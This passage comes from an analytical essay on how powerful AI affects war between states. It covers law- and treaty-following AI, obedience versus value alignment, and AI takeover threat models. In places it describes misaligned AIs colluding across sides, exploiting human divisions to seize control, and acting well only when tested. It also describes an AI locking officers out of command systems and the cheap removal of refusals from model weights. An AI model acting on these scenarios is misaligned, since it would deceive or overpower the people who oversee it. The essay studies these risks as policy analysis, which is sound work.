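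Governments also change, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. A restrained president may lose office or start to want dominance once it is within reach. If the rival would lose 50 by being dominated and 10 by fighting a preventive war, it should attack when it puts the chance of being dominated above 20%. Even good evidence that the current president is restrained won't prevent an attack if the rival sees a 25% chance of an aggressive successor.

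In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government today would also stop an aggressive successor, although they present a change of government as a threat even to promises backed by a large penalty. Changes of government matter most when the penalty is too small or when a signal reveals only what present leaders intend.

### Taking the option away

If no penalty is large enough to deter trampling, a state could try to make it impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The state could build AI that lacks the necessary abilities, such as designing a decisive new weapon, or AI that has them but refuses to use them to trample, even under orders.

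The second kind of guarantee could start with a model specification, a developer's written statement of how its AI should behave. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers could write the same principle into their specifications and train their AIs to follow it. Even a clause that the government could easily delete would send a signal, and a public procedure for changing the specification would make deletion harder. If the government could not delete the clause and every American AI always followed it, the clause would be a guarantee. In both versions, the AI would refuse some of its principal's orders, so the proposal gives up some intent alignment for peace. It closely resembles proposals for AI that follows laws or treaties.

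Patell and Guest acknowledge several obstacles. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and users have found many ways to get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. If developers did succeed, the United States would still have to prove it to rivals while trying to keep its technical secrets from them. It would also have to show that nobody had altered the AI after the inspection, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply remove its refusals.

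Even if rivals inspected every known AI, the United States might have another one in a secret data centre. To rule this out, they might have to track a large share of the country's computing power. And an AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help.

AI systems also help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the clause on. If each did so with 90% reliability, the clause would more likely than not be gone by the seventh generation. A clause that engineers could never remove would last longer, but it would be dangerous because engineers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and because someone could use the same method to make much worse principles permanent.

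Limits on particular weapons may be easier to check than limits on a general-purpose AI. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Its owner could try to unlock it by faking evidence of an attack, and an enemy could try to keep it locked by hiding a real one. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory is simpler because it only has to detect its location. Rivals would still worry about weapons without such locks.

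Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. The wording would matter a lot. A 2014 war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. Under that definition, an AI-run attack that took an afternoon and involved no soldiers might not count.

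A modest change could be enough to reassure a real rival, because it would doubt that it would otherwise be trampled. No single measure would reassure a rival that was certain of it. Suppose a rival sees a 60% chance that AI can give a state enough of an advantage to trample others, a 70% chance that America gets it if so, and a 60% chance that America then abuses it. The rival's overall chance of being trampled is about 25%, above the 20% at which it would attack. If American restraint lowers the chance of abuse to 45%, the overall chance drops to 19% and the rival waits. This seems the best case for restraint, and it suggests that Patell and Guest's weaker measures deserve more attention than their nearly impossible guarantees.

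### The proposals of late 2026

Patell and Guest want to limit what a state does with powerful AI, while the main proposals of autumn 2026 deal with accidents or with how companies and states develop AI.

In September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold an AI dialogue in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). These steps address the problem of information, because if one side's AI caused an accident, its government could explain before the other retaliated. The other side would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and neither government gives up any action it might later want to take.

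Three days after those announcements, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord's checks might catch an AI that ignores its specification, so they bear on the problem of steering. But they do little to reassure Beijing, because they are promises between American companies and their own government and are not legally binding (Kanchwala (2026), *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

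Anthropic's chief executive went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and they would seek a verified arrangement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.

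Evaluators who can observe models during training could help verify agreements and track successor models, since they would see what changes from one model to the next. They could not rule out a secret project elsewhere, and a foreign government would need its own reasons to trust them. The speed limits bear more directly on preventive war, since slow shifts in power are less dangerous than fast ones in Powell's model. To reduce the risk of war between two countries, the limits would have to bind both.

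Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it cooperates with China on safety, which may make a deal harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Both countries might be safer if AI developed more slowly, but they could still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. A trade threat might get China to negotiate, but it would not make America's later promises easier to believe.

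Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that the two countries won't trust each other and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The pact is the most direct attempt to solve the commitment problem. It needs good verification, because a brake on known projects would give a country more reason to hide others. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, surveys methods the two countries could use, separately or together, and argues that a slowdown by one country alone would not work. Even with good verification, the brakes would have to hold when one country was far enough ahead to gain most by releasing them.

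## Limits on obedience: AI that follows law, treaties or wider values

An agreement is easier to trust if the AI that carries it out will refuse an order to break it. Such an AI is not fully intent-aligned, because it puts the law, the text of a treaty, or the values of a whole society ahead of its principal's wishes.

Suppose a government orders its AI to plan a surprise attack on a neighbour. An intent-aligned AI would plan it, but an AI limited by law, treaties or wider values might refuse, as human soldiers sometimes do. A refusal could prevent that attack, but it would make war less likely in general only if it also changed how the two governments bargain.

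### What a refusal is worth

In the province example, the prize is worth 100, and governments A and B each lose 10 if they fight. Suppose an attack that an AI plans in secret has a 65% chance of success. A government whose AI refuses can still have its officers plan an attack, but the other side will see it coming, so the chance of success falls to 50%. A surprise attack is worth 55 to the attacker, and an open attack is worth 40.

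| Whose AI will plan a surprise attack | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Shares for A that avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 55 | None |
| Only A's | 55 | 40 | 55 to 60 |
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Only A's, and B's AI is also slow to defend | 65 | 40 | None |

If both AIs are willing to plan the attack, no division of the province satisfies both governments. Like Fearon's gunslingers, each government would do best by attacking first. If both AIs refuse, there is again the usual bargaining range of divisions that both governments would accept.

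When only B's AI refuses, a deal is still possible, but A gets at least 55. So one-sided restraint here leaves B with less of the province but doesn't lead to an attack. That loss gives B's government a reason to remove the limit.

Restraint does invite an attack if it weakens B's defence. In the last row, B's AI does not fire back until it has established who attacked first, so A's surprise attack succeeds 75% of the time. A then wants at least 65, which leaves B at most 35, and B would rather attack openly than accept that. A good limit would therefore stop an AI from starting a war but leave it ready to defend its country. The other government also has to know about the limit. If A believes that B's AI would plan a surprise attack, A may strike to prevent one, even if the AI would have refused.

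### A society's values

Nay's alternative to intent alignment is to have AI learn a regularly updated set of shared values. People would choose these values through democratic deliberation, without AI taking part, and human institutions would make the final decision when values conflict.

An AI of this kind would consider whether its society would approve of the attack. It should refuse if the attack would benefit only the leader, as in Jackson and Morelli's example of a biased leader.

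A society's values may favour its own wars, and public approval depends on what people believe. A government that says an enemy is about to invade may well win support for striking first. An AI that relied on values people settled on in peacetime would be less likely to be swayed by a surge of public support for war than one that followed each week's polls, but it would also take longer to recognise that people had changed their minds for good reasons.

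One could widen the society to include everyone the AI's actions affect. Suppose A has 50 million people, of whom 60% want the attack, and B has 20 million, of whom 5% do. Only 44% of the two populations together want it, so an AI that counted everyone equally would refuse. If B had only 5 million people, support would be 55% and the AI would plan the attack. Counting everyone equally protects small countries poorly, so the AI would also need some idea of what a majority may not do to a minority, which people also disagree about.

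Some people conclude that nobody should build powerful AI until we know what it should value. A worldwide halt would avoid the problem, but rivals would have to agree to it and trust each other to comply, which they already find difficult.

Societal alignment also does little to reassure a neighbour. B can't easily predict what A's public will want next year, and B's citizens can't vote in A. If B's AI has no limits, A's voters may decide that their own AI should have none either.

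### The law of the land

Law is more definite than a society's values, because countries already have ways to make it, publish it and settle disputes about it. O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose AI agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are equally loyal but obey the law only when it suits their principal. An intent-aligned AI would likewise break the law if its principal wanted it to.

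AI systems can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, so developers would train an agent to obey the law in general and look up whatever applies, without translating each statute into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is more legitimate than having developers choose an AI's values, because laws passed by an elected legislature have a better claim to bind everyone. They point to the complaints in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 after its developers had tried to make its pictures more varied. Critics suspected the company of building its staff's politics into the product.

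In their military example, which is domestic, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the opposing candidate. Human officers might refuse, partly for fear of prison, but AI agents face no such punishment. If the president is also immune from prosecution, as some judges think, the agents have little reason to worry about legal consequences for their principal either. An AI that follows the law would refuse, because murder is clearly illegal.

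It is less clear whether a law-following AI would refuse to help with a surprise attack on another country, because O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws the AI should have to follow. The United Nations Charter forbids most attacks on other states, so an AI bound by it would normally refuse. An AI bound only by its own country's constitution and criminal law might plan the attack as soon as the legislature approved it. Even needing that approval could help, since the leader would have to persuade more people and a public vote would warn the target.

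But people will often disagree about whether the order is legal. The AI could rely on its own reading of the law, but that reading might be eccentric, and every copy of the AI in the army might then act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court, and American judges have usually declined to decide whether a president may start a war.

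The American president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether requiring AI to follow the law would intrude on this power. If the AI has to accept the president's interpretation, a memo from a government lawyer may be enough to make the attack lawful, but if it doesn't have to, it can overrule an elected leader on a question of war.

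Disputed facts cause a similar problem. Suppose the attack is lawful only if the neighbour is about to attack, and the AI starts by giving this a 5% chance. Its government then shows it an intelligence report of an imminent attack. Such a report would appear 90% of the time if an attack were coming, and an honest intelligence service would still produce it 1% of the time if not. The AI should now put the chance that the neighbour is about to attack at about 83%.

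But a leader who wants a war may have had the report written to justify one. If there was a 50% chance of seeing such a report even with a peaceful neighbour, the AI should put the chance of an attack at only about 9%. Its decision therefore depends largely on how much it trusts the government it serves. An AI that trusts its government too much helps start a war on false evidence, while one that trusts it too little may refuse to help when the country is really in danger.

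O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law places duties on persons. An AI is not a person, so an AI told to follow the law has, at present, no legal duties to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties but no rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers this the proposal's central innovation and looks for precedents in existing law, including Spain's.

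O'Keefe and colleagues would require proof that an AI follows the law before a government could use it in sensitive roles. They accept that this might slow the government down while foreign competitors adopt AI without hesitation.

Law-following AI would probably do more to prevent coups than wars. Almost every country's law forbids coups, but it often leaves the government considerable freedom to attack other countries. A neighbouring country also has no say in that law and can't stop the legislature from changing it.

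### A treaty written for machines

A treaty does give the neighbour a say. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that states agree on a text and deploy AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where these would breach it. An agent that receives the order to plan a surprise attack would then go through roughly these steps:

1. Check whether the goal, or any step towards it, might breach the treaty.
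2. Find the relevant clause and work out its plausible meanings.
3. If the text is unclear, consult other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty names.
4. Estimate the chance that the attack would be a breach, and compare it with the level of legal risk that the treaty allows.
5. Refuse if the chance is too high, and perhaps suggest something else.

If the treaty bans surprise attacks, A's AI refuses an order to launch one even when A's law permits it, and B's AI would refuse a similar order. This puts the two governments in the third row of the table, where any share for A between 40 and 60 avoids war.

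Maas and Olasunkanmi also identify a problem that treaty-following AI could solve for a government that means to keep its word. Without such limits, a loyal AI might break a treaty on its own initiative because it judges that this would help its government. The other side can't tell whether the government ordered the breach and may assume that it did. A government that can show that its AI will not break treaties in this way can make promises more easily.

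Making sure that an AI interprets a treaty fairly may be harder than making sure that it can interpret one well. AI-written entries in a leading international law competition for students received average to superior marks in 2025, and a few were close to perfect. But government lawyers tend to choose whichever defensible interpretation favours their side, and Maas and Olasunkanmi think it unlikely that states would want AI that never did the same. Two AIs that follow the same treaty could then disagree about what it permits. An AI that is eager to please might also accept a far-fetched claim about a neighbouring state's plans because the claim would make it legal to attack that state.

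Checking for this is difficult because the reasoning that an AI writes out is not always the reasoning behind its answer, and an AI may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could test the agents until both sides were satisfied with the answers, even if nobody could confirm how the agents reached them. They hope that building the limits into the AI would reduce the need for intrusive inspections. But each side would still have to verify that the other was using the tested agents, so some of the inspections would move from military bases to data centres.

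A government could also tamper with the sources an AI uses to interpret the treaty. Under international law, the meaning of a treaty depends partly on how the parties have behaved since they signed it, so false records of their behaviour could change how an AI reads it. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. The parties could reduce this danger by limiting their agents to authenticated records.

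The treaty may have simpler loopholes. If it covers only military agents, the government can give the order to an AI in another department or have human officers plan the attack. An agent might also argue that the treaty doesn't bind it because treaties bind states and it is not a state. Maas and Olasunkanmi would close this last loophole by having the treaty name the agents it covers, but they don't say when a state should be able to withdraw.

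Together, these weaknesses can make a promise too unreliable even when each safeguard looks fairly good. In the earlier example of a rising power, the declining side would wait only if it thought the rising side's promise was at least 76% reliable. Suppose it sees a 95% chance that the other side's agents really follow the treaty, a 90% chance that the other side won't bypass those agents, and an 85% chance that it won't withdraw from it. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 73%, slightly less than the declining side needs.

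If the rival never signs, or signs and then uses other agents, the treaty leaves the honest side in the second row of the table. A state can normally suspend a treaty after the other side seriously breaches it, and the AI could take this into account. But the AI would have to decide whether a breach had happened, using evidence from a government that might want to be free of the treaty.

### When a state wants the limit removed

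None of these designs works for long if the government can retrain the AI or buy another one. Developers already train models to follow published rules, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, such documents have drawn on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on texts that include the laws of war. O'Keefe and colleagues found that leading companies were already telling their AI agents to follow the law.

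But a company can rewrite its own rules, and a government can pressure the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Secretary of War Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating the company a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

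Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures, which did not seem to her to be aimed at the government's stated security interests (Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*). On 27 August she ruled for the company, calling the evidence for the government's actions "slim" and the designation "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

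Lin's ruling was only a partial victory for Anthropic. MeriTalk reported that an appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions during a separate case about a designation under another law. Lin's ruling also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, and a government lawyer said it intended to finish by 30 September (Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk*).

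The court protected Anthropic from punishment for criticising the government, but it did not, and probably could not, make the Pentagon use an AI with limits the Pentagon disliked. A state that wants an AI without a particular limit needs only one capable supplier willing to provide it. If five suppliers each had an independent 70% chance of insisting on the same limit, the chance that all five would insist on it would be only about 17%. According to TechSpot, court documents showed that rivals, including OpenAI, were preparing to replace Anthropic in parts of the government, though we cannot infer from this which limits they would have insisted on.

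Law-following AI might not have satisfied Anthropic either, because the two sides were arguing about limits that went beyond the law. "All lawful purposes" is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues propose, at least if an independent body decides what is lawful.

Anthropic's two exclusions also would not have prevented the surprise attack in the example, because an AI that plans an attack for human crews to carry out is neither spying on citizens nor an autonomous weapon. The United States attacked Iran the day after the first measures against Anthropic, and TechSpot reports that the military used Claude in that war. The case is therefore better evidence of how a state treats limits it dislikes than of whether such limits prevent wars.

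Still, the Pentagon expected to need about seven months to replace Anthropic completely. A limit that takes that long to remove might stop a leader from acting on impulse. If the neighbour can see the change happening, it also gets warning of the attack. But a government can avoid the delay by keeping in reserve a second AI that has no such limits.

### Obedience first

A limit that nobody can remove is dangerous if the AI applies it wrongly. Suppose B is about to attack, and A's AI mistakes A's defensive preparations for an illegal attack. If the AI merely declines to help, officers can do the work themselves and engineers can retrain it later. If it also locks the officers out of their command system, nobody can correct the mistake in time.

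An AI that refuses an order should do no more than decline to help. The limits on its obedience will then last only as long as the people who control its training want them to, and neighbouring states know this. A state could make these limits more durable by dividing that control, for instance by requiring the legislature's consent to any retraining. O'Keefe and colleagues mention computer chips that would run only certified law-following agents. They also suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges settle disputes about the law that governs AI, so that no single judge could redirect every agent at once.

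An AI that overrides people is hard to correct, which is a strong argument for building obedient AI first. Obedient AI is also probably easier to build, and it lets people catch some mistakes before they cause harm. If it concludes that the best way to cure cancer is to kill all the patients, its operator can ask what the plan is and tell it to stop. An AI whose goal really is to follow instructions should also answer honestly when its operator asks about its aims, and accept new aims. Once such an AI was more capable than people, it could help them work out how to build AI with better values.

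On this view, obedience is only a temporary stage. Someone malevolent would eventually gain control of an obedient AGI, so the final goal is still AI aligned with human values in general. In the meantime, only a few people could safely command AGI. Their governments would need good communication and agreements with one another, and would have to stop AGI from spreading, by force if necessary.

The people in charge would also have to give up control at the end, which Nay expects them to resist. The later stage may never come if one of the first holders uses an obedient AI to take control of everything.

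Much therefore depends on how long the stage lasts. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that somebody orders an obedient AGI to start a catastrophic war. The total risk is then about 10% over five years and about 45% over thirty. If an early attempt to give AI good values had a 20% chance of producing an equally bad disaster that nobody could correct, obedience would be safer only if the stage lasted less than about 11 years. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree about the dangers of both approaches and still disagree about which should come first, because they expect the stage to last for different lengths of time.

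There is also a middle option. An AI can follow nearly all instructions, accept shutdown and retraining, and still refuse to plan a surprise attack. Developers could build one without solving ethics, but they would have to make the refusal reliable. Two governments with otherwise obedient AI could agree on this narrow limit during the first stage, when, judging by the table, they would need it most.

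## Wars between human-AI coalitions compared with AI takeover

Two governments can limit their AIs by agreement only if the AIs obey them. Misaligned AIs might instead seize control from both governments and everyone else. Such an AI takeover would be a different disaster from a war between human-AI coalitions, in which each side consists of people and the AIs that serve them.

| | AI takeover | War between human-AI coalitions |
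|---|---|---|
| Who fights whom | Misaligned AIs against humanity | People and their AIs against other people and their AIs |
| What holds each side together | Shared aims or deals among the AIs, and a common threat among the people | The AIs' obedience, and whatever already unites a state, firm or faction |
| What must go wrong | Engineers fail to align powerful AI, and people can't stop it | Rivals fail to reach a deal or to trust one |
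| How bad the result is | People lose control, probably for good, and may die out | Anything from a border clash to a nuclear war, after which survivors might rebuild or live under a permanent victor |
| What would prevent it | Better alignment, monitoring and the power to shut AI down | Agreements that rivals can check, secure deterrents, slower shifts in power and AI that refuses some orders |

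Some people doubt that the distinction between wars among human-AI coalitions and AI takeover matters much. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposed studying "misaligned coalitions" instead, meaning groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. If someone tells an AI agent to do something terrible, most of what follows looks the same as if the AI had chosen to do it. The defences also overlap. For example, engineers looking for a hidden trigger that makes an AI turn on its owner face much the same problem whether a saboteur planted it or it arose in training. The talk concluded that outsiders usually don't need to know who is in charge inside the coalition.

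That seems right for a security team trying to stop an attack, but less so for a government trying to prevent a war. A ceasefire agreement with the enemy's leaders is worthless if their AI controls them, because they can't order the AI to stop fighting. It also matters a great deal to the people on the winning side whether they or their AIs have won.

### A war between AIs and humanity

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applied Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AIs. Goldstein considered AIs whose goals conflict with ours, who can reason strategically and who have roughly human levels of power. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

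AIs could fight such a war without a government, though they might acquire one. Goldstein imagined them first going on strike at the companies that use them, then pooling money for research, paying for police forces to protect themselves, and eventually raising taxes. They could also fight a civil war, and a successful rebellion in a weak state could turn it into an AI state.

Goldstein gave three main reasons why AIs and people might fail to reach a deal, and some apply more than others to wars between human-AI coalitions.

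The first is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. AIs might fight over computer networks instead of land, biological and chemical weapons would not hurt them, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. This uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal, because both sides could be equally unsure. But AIs and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may assume they can't lose. With the costs of war in the earlier province example, people who were certain of winning would fight unless the AIs put their own chance of winning below 0.2.

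Human-AI coalitions would know more about each other than people would know about rebel AIs. Each coalition could test its own AI to get a rough idea of what a similar one would do for the other side. They could also compare budgets and draw on past dealings, and few governments assume that a rival state can't fight back. Still, a rival government's AI is hard to measure, and no one has seen a war between two armies run by AGI.

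Goldstein's second reason, shifts in power, applies most directly to coalitions. AIs improve as developers give them more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves. People would then expect the AIs to demand better terms later. Some possible compromises would shift power further. Letting AIs improve themselves a little would make them slightly stronger, and giving people an off switch would make the AIs weaker.

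AI progress changes the odds between two human-AI coalitions only when one gains strength faster than the other. If their AIs start equal and both double in strength every year, the odds stay even. But if people without AI start equal to an AI that doubles in strength every year, the AI is eight times stronger after three years. If the odds of winning are proportional to strength, the people's chance has fallen from 50% to 11%. A coalition that falls behind can also copy or steal its rival's methods, while humanity as a whole can't catch up with an AI by becoming more like one. The danger between coalitions comes from temporary leads, which can be large and sudden enough to prompt a preventive war.

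Goldstein's third reason is about keeping a war limited once it starts. Enemies often stop at focal points, which are lines that both sides can recognise without discussing them, such as a shoreline, a border or the use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, and an obvious line helps to give it that confidence.

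In a war against AIs, people may have no enemy civilians, cities or territory to spare in return for mercy to their own. The AIs' data centres may even stand inside human cities. Without this chance to trade restraint, total war is more likely. That danger is much weaker between two human-AI coalitions, because both would have cities, prisoners and borders, and would inherit the Geneva Conventions. They would still have to settle some new questions, such as whether a data centre that serves both hospitals and drones is a fair target, but their wars seem more likely to stop short of destroying everyone.

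Some of Goldstein's remedies, such as better tests of AI capabilities and caps on their growth, would help against both AI takeover and wars between human-AI coalitions. Others would help only against takeover. For example, people could give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list that pairs each human city with a computer cluster they would destroy if AIs destroyed that city.

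Goldstein suggested giving each AI a strong national identity, so that it would side with its country and not with other AIs. That would make an AI uprising harder to organise, but it would also make the AIs more willing to fight other countries. The proposal might therefore reduce the risk of takeover while raising the risk of war.

### Do shared values keep the peace?

An online exchange between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's paper, according to *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the forum post that introduced it. Barnett argued that peace depends on the costs of war and the benefits of trade, and very little on shared values. Economists often model strangers, firms and countries as indifferent to one another, and such models seldom predict war as the normal outcome. Barnett saw no reason why AIs with alien goals should be different.

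Barnett also noted that most people expect genetically engineered humans to trade with everyone else even if they become far more intelligent. People usually explain this by assuming that the engineered humans would share our values, but the models predict trade without that assumption. Barnett accepted that a war between AIs and people was plausible, but not the default, and doubted that the sides would divide neatly into humans and machines.

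Dai replied that AIs might be 99% sure of winning while people thought their own chances were even. People also couldn't be sure that the AIs would keep a promise after becoming stronger. If people consumed a great deal and produced very little, society would have little reason to protect them. Such groups have often lost everything, as landlords did after communist takeovers. Dai thought empathy must explain some of the present peace. Barnett pointed out that people had empathy in 1500 too, when wars were more common, and suggested that wealth and trade might explain more of the decline in war.

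The most important disagreement is probably about what people would still be worth to an AI. *AGI and war* responds to a similar argument, Garett Jones's argument from trade. Most of the value of production now goes to human workers, so a conqueror who killed them would destroy the most valuable thing there was to take, but AGI could change that.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, developed a formal model that supports Barnett. In the model, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by letting it pass, the ASI does better by buying the zinc than by stealing it. If they can't punish the ASI but can move to a rival ASI's territory, it takes less so that they will stay. If they can't leave either, a patient ASI still lets them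 keep enough to go on working, like a dictator who expects to rule for decades. Thompson concluded that the worst outcome requires an ASI that people can neither punish nor escape and that cares little about the future.

A patient ASI gains by leaving people in place only if it can't do better by replacing them. Suppose people produce 100 a year as long as the ASI takes no more than 60. Taking everything would bring it 100 once, while taking 60 a year would bring it 120 after two years. But if machines on the same land could produce 500 a year, a patient ASI would have a reason to remove the people.

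Even if Barnett is also right about war, people could still end up with almost nothing. Suppose AIs have a 99% chance of winning a prize of 100 and would lose only 0.5 from the fighting itself. The losses from war make a peaceful deal possible, but the AIs would refuse any share below 98.5, which leaves people at most 1.5.

The argument is more convincing for coalitions of similar strength, since each can badly damage the other and makes things the other wants. It also implies that alignment won't bring peace by itself, because shared values won't prevent wars if a lack of them isn't the cause.

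### AIs that exploit human quarrels

A takeover might begin as a war between people. Misaligned AIs could offer to help one government against another, then turn on whichever government was left. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models how a divided side loses to a common threat. In the paper, that threat is a movement of people, mainly in the AI industry, who want AI to replace human workers. Applying the model to misaligned AIs is an extension, but the mathematics is the same.

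Each side in the model consists of one or more parts, which fight a series of battles. A side's chance of winning a battle depends on the strength of one of its parts compared with one of the enemy's. It wins the whole conflict when it is ahead by as many battles as the enemy has parts. If the defenders have m parts, and the attackers have n parts and s times the defenders' total strength, the defenders win with probability

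(1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) if sm = n. The table applies this formula to people who face a single, united group of AIs.

| The human side | If the AIs are a quarter as strong | If the AIs are twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| United | 80% | 33% |
| In two parts | 86% | 24% |
| In five parts | 73% | 10% |

A small amount of division can help against weak AIs, because people can lose a battle and still have another group to fight with. But Park and Tegmark proved that unity is always best when the threat is strong enough. They also gave historical examples, such as Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97, in which 38,000 troops overcame 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian soldiers by defeating the Piedmontese first.

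People may still fail to unite, because unity has a cost that each member pays now for a benefit that comes later. In the last column, joining two parts together raises the chance of victory by about 9.5 percentage points, so each member should pay up to 9.5% of what victory would be worth to it. Park and Tegmark identified five attitudes that make members refuse:

- Myopia, or caring too little about the future.
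- Naivety, or underestimating the harm that defeat would bring.
- Collaborationism, or expecting to gain from the other side's victory.
- Defeatism, or believing that the other side will win whatever happens.
- Complacency, or believing that it will lose whatever happens.

Rival governments could easily have all five. If they thought the AIs were a hundred times as strong as people, for instance, uniting would seem to raise their chances by only half a percentage point. A government that wrongly believed its own AI was loyal would also act like a collaborator, since it would welcome that AI's victories over other countries.

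### AIs that change sides

A war between coalitions could also become a takeover if the AIs on both sides made peace with each other and turned on their principals. Suppose each side's AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned. The chance that both are misaligned is 4% if these chances are independent, but it could be close to 20% if the two governments use copies of the same model. This supports another of Goldstein's suggestions, to build AIs with a wide range of designs so that it is harder for them to work together.

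Two treacherous AIs might have trouble trusting each other, because each would know that the other had lied to its principal to gain power. They might need an arrangement that left both strong enough to punish a betrayal. Either AI might also prefer to ally with a human government that needs its help rather than with another AI that doesn't.

If governments know that their AIs might desert, they have a reason to avoid war. In the earlier example of a province worth 100, war cost each government 10. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a war would end in a takeover, which each government counts as a loss of 200. This adds 20 to each side's expected cost, which widens the bargaining range from 40–60 to 20–80. Solving alignment removes that extra cost. This is one of the clearest ways in which alignment could make war more likely, though only if the governments had recognised the danger.

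### Small wars and unsafe AI

War can also push governments into using AI that they would otherwise reject. Most research on AI and war is about the great powers, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) covers all other kinds of conflict, including civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts with armed groups. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues tested the common assumption that such conflicts matter much less for catastrophic risk than a war between great powers. The alternative, which they divided into three hypotheses, was that these conflicts matter at least a tenth as much.

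One argument is that small wars make great-power war more likely. The estimate multiplies the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the conflict then escalates, and the chance that nobody defuses it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 small wars in a decade, great powers join on opposite sides in 20% of them, 10% of those escalate, and diplomats defuse 95% of the escalations. The expected number of great-power wars is then 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05. If AI spreads disinformation and leaves less time to talk, so that diplomats defuse only 90%, the expected number doubles to 0.1.

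No proxy war during the Cold War led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues think this was because leaders managed a high risk well, though sometimes they only narrowly avoided war. Leaders had hours to make decisions, for example, and AI could reduce that to seconds. Kempkey and colleagues were more confident that small wars in the AI era would raise the risk of great-power war than that the increase would be large.

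The second hypothesis is that small wars increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Fighters learn things in battle that they can't learn from a manual or a downloaded model. Kempkey and colleagues judged this effect likely, but noted that war zones have so far spread human skills, such as flying drones, rather than advanced AI.

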